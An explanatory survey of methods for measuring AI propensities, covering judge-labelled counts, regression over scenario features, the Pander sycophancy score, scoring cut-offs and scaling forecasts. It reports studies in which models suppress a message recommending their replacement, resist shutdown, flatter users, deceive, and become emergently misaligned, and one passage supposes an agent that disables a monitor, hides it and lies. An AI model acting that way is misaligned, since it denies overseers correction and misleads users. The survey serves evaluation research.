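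All of these rates depend on the judge. The researchers used the same judge for the forecasts and the outcomes, so a good forecast predicts the judge's labels, including its mistakes. These mistakes matter most for rare behaviours. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand would add about 100 false cases per 100,000, nearly three times the measured rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

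The method also can't measure very rare failures. By the formula above, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so some researchers extrapolate from the most extreme prompts instead. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts only with other counts, so their results don't show whether counting predicts real use better than answer probabilities would.

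### Continuous estimates from yes-or-no labels

A yes-or-no label carries little information on its own, but with enough labels a statistical model can estimate quantities that vary continuously. Järviniemi and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, did this with 628,653 labelled samples from 23 models. They placed the models in 11 scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using it. They then fitted a logistic regression:

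log-odds of misbehaviour = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here b is the starting level for a given model in a given scenario, and each c is the shift caused by one of the 12 features that the researchers varied, such as a threat to replace the AI. The fit gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each shift.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 samples without a threat and in 40 of 1,000 with one. The odds of misbehavior rise by a factor of 2.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 3.5. The regression combines many such comparisons on the assumption that a feature shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever it appears.

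The regression showed, for example, that giving the AI a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, had a fairly consistent effect. Where either change made a clear difference for a model in a scenario, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not acting mainly for the consequences. The researchers caution that whether it would achieve anything was less conspicuous in their scenarios than the threats and conflicts.

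They prefer to study such changes because an absolute rate can have several explanations. If a model resists shutdown in a scenario designed to elicit resistance, it may have a general tendency to protect itself, or whoever wrote the scenario may have found a prompt that could push the model into almost anything. Removing the threat and keeping everything else the same helps to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI counts for a different purpose, to forecast how many users a behaviour will affect, and that requires the absolute rate on realistic prompts. Explaining a behaviour requires controlled changes instead, and the prompts can be artificial.

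However, the regression needs some misbehaviour in the data. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced none, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. They tested the revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features to avoid building in the effects they were looking for. Even so, many models never misbehaved in some scenarios, and the researchers left six models out of one of the main comparisons because their data were inconclusive. If a behaviour never appears in the samples, a count gives only an upper limit on its rate, but answer probabilities could still differ between models.

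Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use right and wrong answers to estimate a propensity that no single answer reveals. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. Each question therefore has a band of propensities within which a model will probably answer correctly. On a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. The probability of a correct answer is

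P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

In this formula, θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the ends of the band, and a sets how sharply the probability falls at the ends. The fall is sharper for narrower bands. The factor A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. If the steepness is 1 before the adjustment for width, a model at −1 on the scale is certain to answer this question correctly. The probability falls to 0.90 at 0, 0.54 at 1 and 0.17 at 2.

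The researchers then look for the θ that makes a model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. If a model gets most questions right when their bands include 0.5, but fails those whose bands end below 0, its propensity is probably around 0.5. The estimate can fall anywhere on the scale, even though each answer is either right or wrong.

To test the method, they wrote about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities, including risk aversion and a habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 assigned the bands by following a written guide. They then instructed 12 models to behave at seven levels, from −3 to +3, and checked whether the estimates rose and fell with the instructed level. The correlation between instructed and estimated levels was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity, but only 0.12 for one model's introversion. At one setting,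 the estimate for OpenAI's o1 was −13.68 with an error of 393, too large for the answers to indicate the model's level.

The bands also helped a little in predicting which questions a model would get right. On benchmarks left out of the predictor's training, adding the bands to information about the abilities each question requires raised the accuracy score by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There was no clear gain on new questions from benchmarks it had trained on. The predictor used the bands assigned to the questions rather than the propensities estimated for the models, and it predicted correct answers rather than misbehaviour. The study shows that binary data can yield a continuous propensity score, but it provides little evidence about whether that score would predict harm.

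### Who can count answers and who can read probabilities

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can count its answers. According to *Create chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's API reference, a single request can return up to 128 answers, and the default temperature is 1. With a model that supports 128 answers per request, the 1,024 answers that Scholten and colleagues drew for a query would take eight requests. The user pays for every token in every answer.

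Access to token probabilities depends on the provider and the model. OpenAI offers an option to return the log-probabilities of the tokens in the model's own answer, but notes that support for its settings can differ, particularly for newer reasoning models. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for GPT-5 models stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Where the option works, a second setting also returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which is often enough to read the probability of each letter in a forced-choice item. But the probabilities at each position depend on the text the model has already written, so they don't give the probability of a longer answer prepared by a researcher.

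In July 2025, Google added log-probabilities for the chosen token and its most likely alternatives to its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Newer models may not provide them. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, although the option still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

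Anthropic has an interface that lets developers use OpenAI's software with Claude. According to its documentation, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities. Anthropic also notes that most unsupported settings are "silently ignored", so a program that asks for log-probabilities may receive neither the numbers nor an error. The interface returns only one answer per request.

Researchers can download and run open-weight models themselves, which gives them access to all the probabilities. Studies that rely on these probabilities therefore tend to cover open models and leave out many of the newest commercial ones. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tests covering both use log-probabilities, where available, for multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning. Where a provider doesn't supply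 them, evaluators should score the generated text instead, record the change, and not pool the two kinds of result, since the same model can score differently under each. For toxicity and resistance to attacks, the framework uses generated text from the start.

Outsiders can count answers, but they lack OpenAI's conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to their release. They had each of three GPT-5 models write new final answers to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. The judge also used the models' private reasoning to detect behaviours such as presenting made-up facts as true,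 and outsiders usually can't see that reasoning. Without it, the average error for the misalignment behaviours was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, although that difference could be due to chance.

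## The case for grading answers on a scale

A yes-or-no label gives faint flattery and outright flattery the same score if both fall on the same side of the cutoff. Like counting yes-or-no labels, grading uses the text that people see, but it also records how far each answer goes. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail but tells a boss who expects it to close that it "might not work out but there is still hope". The employee moves towards the boss's view without endorsing it, so a test that only checks for agreement would record no sycophancy.

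Like counting, grading needs only the written answer, so it also works on commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. But it relies heavily on the judge, which has to decide how sycophantic an answer is as well as whether it is sycophantic.

### The Pander Score

The Pander Score measures how closely the belief a model expresses follows the belief its user seems to hold. Botas and colleagues collected 349 propositions on seven subjects, including history, nutrition, politics and the paranormal. Two language models wrote roughly 32 prompts for each proposition, some in the voice of a doubter, some in the voice of a believer and some neutral.

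Two judge models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then estimated how strongly the writer of each prompt seemed to believe the proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their instructions' example, a user who asks the model to debunk the "myth" that the earth is flat scores 0.1, and one who wants help explaining to friends that the earth is flat scores 0.8.

Eighteen models answered the prompts, and the same two judges estimated the belief that each answer expressed. The instructions define this belief as the price that someone who sincerely gave the answer would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true. A price of 30 cents means a belief of 0.30. The researchers averaged the two estimates, or discarded the item if they differed by more than 0.2.

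A model should change its answer if the user supplies good evidence. So the researchers told the prompt writers not to include new evidence, and dropped any prompt in which either judge found some.

For each model and proposition, they fitted a straight line:

log-odds of the model's expressed belief = α + β × log-odds of the user's apparent belief

Here α is the model's position when the user seems neutral, because a belief of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. The slope β is how far the model moves for each unit the user moves. The Pander Score is the average slope over all the propositions, weighted by the number of usable prompts and multiplied by 100.

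Suppose a model answers three prompts about one proposition as follows.

| User's apparent belief | Log-odds | Model's expressed belief | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

From the first row to the last, the user's log-odds rise by 2.77 and the model's by 1.05. The slope is 1.05 / 2.77 = 0.38, so the model moves about 38% as far as the user. Botas and colleagues found this slope for Gemini 3.7 Flash on one of their propositions.

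A count of changed endorsements would include this shift, because the model's belief crosses 0.5. It would leave out a shift from 0.05 to 0.13 in a model with the same slope.

Log-odds spread out the values near 0 and 1, so small judging errors there have a large effect on the slope. The result therefore depends partly on whether a judge can tell "almost certainly false" from "certainly false". The researchers also publish slopes on the plain scale from 0 to 1.

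They calculated separate scores for conversational prompts, in which the user mostly wants an answer to a question, and instructional prompts, in which the user assigns a task. These were the scores for one leading model from each developer in August 2026.

| Model | Conversational | Instructional |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 18 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
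| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models scored higher on instructions than in conversation, so a developer who tested only questions would have missed much of the behaviour being measured. Some instructions, such as a harmless request to write one side of a debate, call for an answer that follows the user's premise. To exclude these, the researchers kept only the prompts for which two further judges were at least 90% certain that the truth of the claim mattered. For example, a doctor who asks for a report supporting a patient's discharge needs to know if the symptoms suggest the patient should stay. In one test, when a user asked for a sign that included an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable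 5 wrote the sign with a corrected number.

Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. Claude Fable 5's conversational score of 1 combines −8 on contested social science, where the model leans away from the user's view, with +17 on moral claims. An overall score near zero therefore doesn't show that the user's opinion has no effect. A low score isn't always good either, because a model that never changed its mind, even when given new evidence, would score zero.

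### How far to trust the judges

Botas and colleagues compared the judges with paid online raters. They removed the ratings of people who failed attention checks and took the median of the remaining ratings for each item. The judges' estimates correlated with these medians at 0.77 for the belief in an answer and 0.83 for the belief in a prompt. The correlations with individual ratings were lower, at 0.54 and 0.76.

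The raters were an imperfect standard. Before filtering, 71% of answer ratings took less time than an average reader would need to read the text. The judges predicted the other raters' consensus on answers better than a single rater did (a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.51). For prompts, the difference was too small to be sure of.

The researchers also checked whether the judges' estimates were consistent with one another. The degrees of belief in a claim and in its opposite should add up to 1. When the judges scored the same answers against both, the sum differed from 1 by only 0.03 on average.

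These checks show that the judges can put answers in roughly the right order, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the slopes are the right size. Every model's instructional score was 6 to 34 points higher when GPT-5.4-mini was the only judge than when Gemini 3 Flash was. Scores also depended on which model wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on GPT-5.4-mini's prompts than on Gemini 3 Flash's. Claude Fable 5's score near zero is therefore partly a result of mixing the two sets of prompts.

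The ranking of the models was much more stable. Changing the judge or the prompt writer rarely reordered models whose scores were clearly different. So the Pander Score is good evidence that GLM-5.2 defers to users more than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but weaker evidence that GLM-5.2 moves exactly 28% as far as users do.

Judging errors can also bias the slope. Random errors in estimating the user's belief make it flatter, a standard effect in regression, while random errors in estimating the model's belief mainly add scatter. The slope could also come out too steep, because the judges see the user's prompt along with the answer, and a confident user might lead them to overestimate the answer's confidence. Three Claude models scored close to zero or below it in conversation, which suggests that this last bias is not large.

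### What a pass-or-fail verdict leaves out

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tried to measure how much information a yes-or-no verdict loses. A Gemini judge marked 8,830 answers from eight Gemini models from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, untruthfulness and compliance. Keough counted an answer as challenging the user if its compliance mark was 3 or lower. This yes-or-no verdict explained only 29% of the variance in the judge's sycophancy marks. An answer can decline a request and still flatter the user, for example by opening with "I respect your perspective, but...".

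However, the cut-off accounts for little of the missing 71%. Keough also found that no formula based on the full compliance scale could explain more than 35% of the variance, so keeping all five compliance marks would recover at most another 6 percentage points. The rest is missing because compliance and sycophancy are different behaviours. Many of the prompts asked for praise or agreement and contained nothing a model should refuse. A researcher who wants to measure flattery gains much more from grading flattery itself than from grading refusals more finely.

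The human check on these marks was weak. Keough was one of the five raters, and three others were family members. The main judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was also one of the models being tested.

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) examines the effect of the cut-off on its own. The paper is about training that uses a judge's verdicts as the reward, but the mathematics also applies to tests. Cole assumes that each verdict is based on a score that the judge doesn't report, and that an answer passes if its score is above a cut-off. Multiplying every score's distance from the cut-off by the same positive number changes no verdicts, because no score crosses the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, for example, doubling the distances turns scores of 4, 6 and 7 into 3, 7 and 9, and the verdicts are still fail, pass and pass.

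Suppose that the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the cut-off is τ. Then

share of answers that pass = Φ((μ − τ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The pass rate depends only on the ratio (μ − τ)/σ, so it can't reveal the mean and the standard deviation separately. With a cut-off of 5, a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 give a ratio of 0.5, and so do a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4. Both models would pass 69% of the time. Adding a second cut-off at 3 reveals the difference.

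| Scores | Below 3 (fail) | 3 to 5 (middle grade) | Above 5 (pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 6, standard deviation 2 | 7% | 24% | 69% |
| Mean 7, standard deviation 4 | 16% | 15% | 69% |

Two cut-offs give two equations, enough to find the two unknowns. Cole proves a more general result for judges that mark several criteria at once, again assuming normally distributed scores. A researcher can't tell from pass-or-fail verdicts whether each criterion's scores have been stretched around its cut-off by a separate amount, even by looking at which criteria pass together. With three or more grades and fixed cut-offs, any such stretch changes the grades. Cole therefore recommends asking whether each criterion is fully, partly or not met, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

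This means that two models could give sycophantic answers equally often while one gave many more extreme answers. A middle grade could reveal the difference. The theorem supports adding a third grade more than it supports using a hundred-point scale, because grades beyond the third do nothing more to rule out a stretch. Finer grades can still help if the scores aren't normally distributed, because a change within one grade is invisible until a new cut-off divides that grade.

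Even if a judge reported exact scores, they could fail to distinguish better answers from a more agreeable style. Suppose that the scores for several criteria, such as clarity, accuracy and completeness, all depend to different degrees on the general quality of an answer. A real improvement in quality would raise each score in proportion to how much it depends on quality. If a model learned an agreeable style that raised the scores in the same proportions, its scores would look like those of a better model. Only evidence from outside the judge, such as known correct answers, could show whether the answers had improved.

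Cole constructed an example with maths questions in which two versions of a model had the same expected share of answers in each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Cole searched real answers four times for an exact case of this kind and found none. The possibility is still a particular concern for sycophancy research, because a judge that gives agreeable answers higher grades may make the same mistake as the user being flattered.

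Cole tested the theory with a small Qwen model trained on maths, science and health questions, and a larger Qwen model as the judge. For maths and science, the judge scored answers on seven criteria. Cole artificially stretched the scores for each criterion in each subject, making 14 cases. Every stretch changed the three-grade results but left the pass-or-fail verdicts the same. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test given both distributions in advance would have detected the change from a 1.5-times stretch at least 96.5% of the time.

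The theory also includes a model of ordinary improvement, in which all the criteria rise or fall together with general quality. This model roughly fitted the maths and science answers, but it predicted changes in the grades of the health answers less well than an assumption of no change. Cole suggests that the medical tasks may have been too varied for the criteria to move together. The proof about stretches doesn't depend on this model, but the account of the hidden distortion does. Most tests of propensities are probably closer to open-ended health advice than to maths answers, so the model's failure on the health answers limits how far that account applies to such tests. Also, no human checked the judge.

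### Thresholds return

Researchers who grade answers often turn the grades back into a count, because readers want to know how often a behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to test for a chosen behaviour and acts them out with the model under test. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it contains. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7, although the tool can also report the average score.

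The average score and the rate can rank models in opposite orders. A model that scores 6 on every transcript has an average of 6 and a rate of 0%, while a model that scores 10 on a fifth of the transcripts and 1 on the rest has an average of 2.8 and a rate of 20%. The rate suits a developer worried about severe cases, while the average is better for detecting mild flattery that appears in nearly every conversation.

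Gupta and colleagues also give judging errors as a reason for the cut-off. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judge models. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their labels, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus agreed with their labels most consistently on low scores (1 to 3) and high scores (7 to 10). If the judge is less reliable in the middle of the scale than at the extremes, a count of high scores may be more trustworthy than an average of all scores.

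This works only if few transcripts score close to 7. Suppose a judge scored every transcript one point too high. The difference between two models' averages would stay the same, but every 6 would become a 7, and the first model's rate in the example would rise from 0% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues also found that scores varied most across repeats in scenarios with middling averages, so some transcripts could cross the cut-off by chance.

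The model that plays the user and supplies the tool results also affects the score, because the judge can only score behaviour that the conversation brings out. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a model to become more and more peppy during a conversation, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The average scores of the two differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 when other models did.

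Africa and Mani (2026) show in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* how the choice of cut-off changes the size of an effect. They studied consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts. In one experiment, they trained models on risky financial advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. They then tested whether consistency training reduced this misalignment.

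GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers normally counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. They checked this choice by applying other cut-offs to about 500,000 existing scores, from 20 evaluations before consistency training and 75 after it.

| Cut-off | Average fall in misalignment rate (percentage points) | Runs in which the rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 98.7% |
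| 25 | 4.3 | 97.3% |
| 30 | 4.3 | 97.3% |
| 35 | 6.7 | 96.0% |
| 40 | 6.7 | 96.0% |

The direction of the effect hardly depends on the cut-off, but the effect is about four times as large at 40 as at 20. The five cut-offs provide only three separate checks, since the results are identical at 25 and 30, and again at 35 and 40. This is presumably because the judge used only a few round numbers. The direction is also less consistent in the paper's main analysis, where misalignment fell in 72% of 160 runs.

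Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training mostly removes borderline answers and has less effect on severe ones, which score below 20. The falls alone aren't enough to establish this, because they depend on how many answers of each kind there were before training. If 2% of answers scored below 20 before training, a fall of 1.6 percentage points would mean that training removed most of them. Comparing the full distributions of scores before and after training would show whether the conclusion is right.

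The cut-off of 30 has become a convention in research on emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses it too, but cites a 2026 position paper by Vansh Gupta and others on how fragile the resulting rates are. In that paper, rescoring identical answers with different judges or cut-offs substantially changed the misalignment rate. Two studies could therefore report different rates for models that behave the same way.

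Domingues and colleagues reduce one source of coarseness by using the judge's token probabilities. They average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the single score that the judge writes. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.40 to a score of 20, 0.35 to 30 and 0.25 to 50. The most likely score is 20, which counts as misaligned, but the weighted average is 31, which doesn't. This method preserves the judge's uncertainty until the researchers apply the cut-off. It also avoids the problem of prepared answers, because the probabilities come from the judge and the tested model wrote the answer being scored.

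Averaging scores and counting misaligned answers sometimes lead to the same conclusion. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had models complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. The same models showed emergent misalignment whether the comparison used average scores or the proportion of misaligned answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the clearest cases, the difference was 3 to 4 points on the 10-point scale, so a reasonable cut-off would be unlikely to hide it. The choice of measure is more likely to matter when effects are small.

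Their check of the judge also shows that repeating a judgement is not enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score 94% of the time when it marked the same completion again, but its agreement with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was only moderate, at 0.63 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Repeated marking reveals a judge's random errors, but finding its consistent errors requires comparing its scores with people's scores or with known answers.

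Finer grades also don't help if the final score combines different behaviours. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured the change in eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the largest possible increase). They compared these changes with the usual single rate, the share of misaligned answers to eight general questions. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical single rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, and the largest difference was most often in deception.

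The deception results warrant some caution because the judges labelled between 46% and 70% of the models' answers as deceptive even before training. Rates that high may reflect provocative prompts or a strict marking guide as much as a tendency to deceive. Measuring the change from the original model removes part of this problem, since the prompts and judges are the same before and after. It doesn't remove errors that depend on how answers are written, because training can change a model's style as well as its honesty.

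## Do smoother scores predict how larger models will behave?

To predict a larger model's behaviour from tests of several small ones, a developer needs the score to keep following its past curve and needs a way to convert the predicted score into the behaviour of interest, such as how often the model flatters its users. A smooth curve is easier to extend than a jagged one, but it guarantees neither condition. Most of the evidence comes from tests of capability, and only some of it applies to propensities.

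### From log-likelihood to a chosen option

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) traced many apparent jumps in ability to scoring thresholds. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why multiple-choice results were still so hard to predict, following their calculation step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks.

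The calculation starts from the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer out of everything it could write. Taking the exponential recovers the probability. Dividing this by the combined probability of all the offered options gives the right answer's share of that total. Accuracy is 1 if this share is larger than any other option's and 0 otherwise.

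For each question, the team measured how closely the score at each step correlated with training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-likelihood, but for only 40% when they used the share among the offered options. Moving from the share to the Brier score made little difference, and moving to accuracy weakened the correlation further. So a continuous score doesn't restore predictability if it is calculated late in this series of steps.

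The link weakens because the later scores also depend on the options other than the one being measured. If a question has one sycophantic option and three others, two models can give the sycophantic option the same probability but get different scores because they give the other three different probabilities.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sycophantic option | 0.30 | 0.30 |
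| Probability of its strongest rival | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Probability of any other text | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sycophantic option's share of the four options | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Most probable option | Sycophantic | Rival |

A developer who predicted that the sycophantic option's probability would stay at 0.30 would get the log-likelihood exactly right but would be wrong about which option has the highest probability. The Brier score, here the sum of squared errors over all four options, would rise from 0.34 to 0.71.

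Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if the move lifts a wrong option above the right answer or drops one below it, so the movements don't cancel out. A good forecast of accuracy would need a separate forecast for every wrong option on every question. The team found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, which offers some hope of making such forecasts. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

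The log-probability margin has the same weakness, because it subtracts the log-probability of a rival answer. The weakness disappears only when a question has two options and the model puts nearly all its probability on the two answer letters, since either probability then determines the other.

Researchers can also skip the log-likelihood and predict the final result directly. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this with 130 training runs and models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

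−log(accuracy) = A / C^α,

where C is the training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.3, ten times as much compute halves the left-hand side, so the predicted accuracy is 71%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and tested it on larger ones, with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2% of the true value. Predicting the log-likelihood first and then converting it to accuracy gave errors of 6 to 7%. The log-likelihood itself tracked accuracy closely, explaining more than 95% of the variation. They attribute the larger errors to the two-stage procedure, in which an error in the first prediction carries over into the second.

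So a count can follow a predictable curve. But when fitting the curve, the researchers excluded results within five percentage points of guessing because those results varied too much. A rare propensity would usually fall in that range.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used models' probabilities early in a training run to forecast accuracy later in the run, after up to 18 times as much compute. They gave models solutions written by an expert or a stronger model and measured how well the models' probabilities matched each solution, for example how often the next token was among the model's five most likely. Forecasts based on these measurements had about half the error of forecasts based on compute or on the model's ordinary prediction error.

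Patel and colleagues also used these scores to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult tests. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' real results, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by prediction error on web text. But it combined 80 scores, using weights fitted to known results on other tests. The best single score, also chosen using those results, reached only 0.54. All 80 scores came from the same probabilities, so much of the gain came from learning which scores mattered.

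### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Some abrupt changes remain after researchers remove the scoring threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mix of text. They found that models with the same pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token) performed about equally well whatever their size.

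On eight of Du and colleagues' twelve tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the exam questions, they also tried the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, and both showed the same tipping point. The Brier score was already falling before that point, but they note that a lower Brier score doesn't always mean better performance.

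A developer who had only seen models above that loss could not have predicted from their flat scores where improvement would begin. Once one model has fallen below that loss, the developer can estimate when others trained on the same data will do so, because loss is fairly predictable.

An apparent jump can also come from luck. Developers usually train one large model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) made 80 copies of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and gave each copy new random weights in its final layers. They then trained the copies on news articles mixed with exam questions.

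When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the copies split into two groups. One scored close to 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The two groups were still visible when the researchers measured negative log-likelihood instead of accuracy, and a statistical test ruled out a single group (p < 0.001). A model three times as large consistently scored in the upper group on the same data.

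In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers. The chance that a model learned the skill mostly rose gradually with size, although individual models tended either to learn it or not. If the chance of acquiring some behaviour were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes, a developer who trained one model of each size would have about a 15% chance of seeing nothing in the first three and the full behaviour in the fourth. A smoother score would not help the developer predict how likely the next model is to acquire the behaviour, because one model per size is not enough to estimate that chance.

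Even the log-likelihood can change in steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens over more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short stretch and levelled off again. They described this with the formula

loss = final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))],

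where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and a is the amount of training, the amount of data or the size of the model. The midpoint of the drop is τ, and λ sets how steep it is.

The drops had similar shapes but happened at different points, and the overall loss is smooth mainly because those points are spread out. Suppose that at each of ten successive model sizes, the loss on a different one of ten tokens falls from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.4 at every size, but it does not show which token the next model will learn.

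This matters for propensity scores that depend on very few tokens, such as the probability that a reply to a harmful request begins with "Sure". It also qualifies the finding about ARC Challenge, because a score can rise with compute on almost every question even when most of the increase happens in one step.

Wang and colleagues found that a token's drop came at a similar point in runs with different random seeds, so chance may matter less for ordinary text than it did in the exam and addition experiments. If so, a developer could use an earlier run to estimate when a given token's probability will change, provided the training data is similar.

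### Choosing the score after the fact

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise a different objection in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They accept that a smoother score could have predicted many past jumps, but point out that people often care about the score that jumped. For example, code that almost works is of little use, and there is no obvious smooth substitute for the share of programs that pass their tests. They add that researchers may find the right smooth score only after the jump shows them what to look for, in which case its success is partly hindsight.

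Shah and colleagues nevertheless expect general capabilities to grow without large jumps relative to compute and research effort, partly because of the historical record. They searched the literature and found only a few cases in which accuracy on a task rose from chance to over 90% in one step. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a test of whether a model judges a decision by its outcome. Both steps increased compute roughly tenfold or more, so models of intermediate size might have shown a gradual rise.

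Researchers can guard against hindsight by choosing a score before testing it on new cases. Patel and colleagues partly did this, using four tests to choose their combination of scores and two others to check it. But they needed known outcomes to find a combination that worked, which supports the objection.

The objection is weaker when a model's whole answer is one sampled token, because the token's probability is then also the behaviour rate, so the smooth score is the one that matters. It is stronger when harm requires several actions in a row. For example, if an agent must switch off a monitor, hide the change and then lie about it, raising the probability of each action from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the probability of all three from 0.13 to 0.73.

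### What carries over to propensities

The arithmetic about rival options applies to any multiple-choice test, including tests of propensities. But there is much less reason to expect a smooth curve for propensities, because better text prediction doesn't imply a steady trend in flattery or power-seeking.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured three propensities in seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each question had two options, and the scores came from the log-probabilities of the answer letters. From the smallest model to the largest, agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61% to 96%, while the share of false answers fell from 53% to 12%. Risky answers to questions about topics such as power, wealth and survival stayed between 37% and 48%, with little trend. A developer would therefore need a separate forecast for each propensity. Some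 propensities don't improve with size at all, and the clearest case is inverse scaling, which the next section covers.

Assistant training can then override the trend. The models' agreement had risen by 35 percentage points over a 144-fold increase in size. Canale trained the models to give the same answer whether or not the user stated a view, aiming to bring agreement down to 55% or less. In two of three runs with the largest model, this took between 128 and 256 examples and more than reversed the rise.

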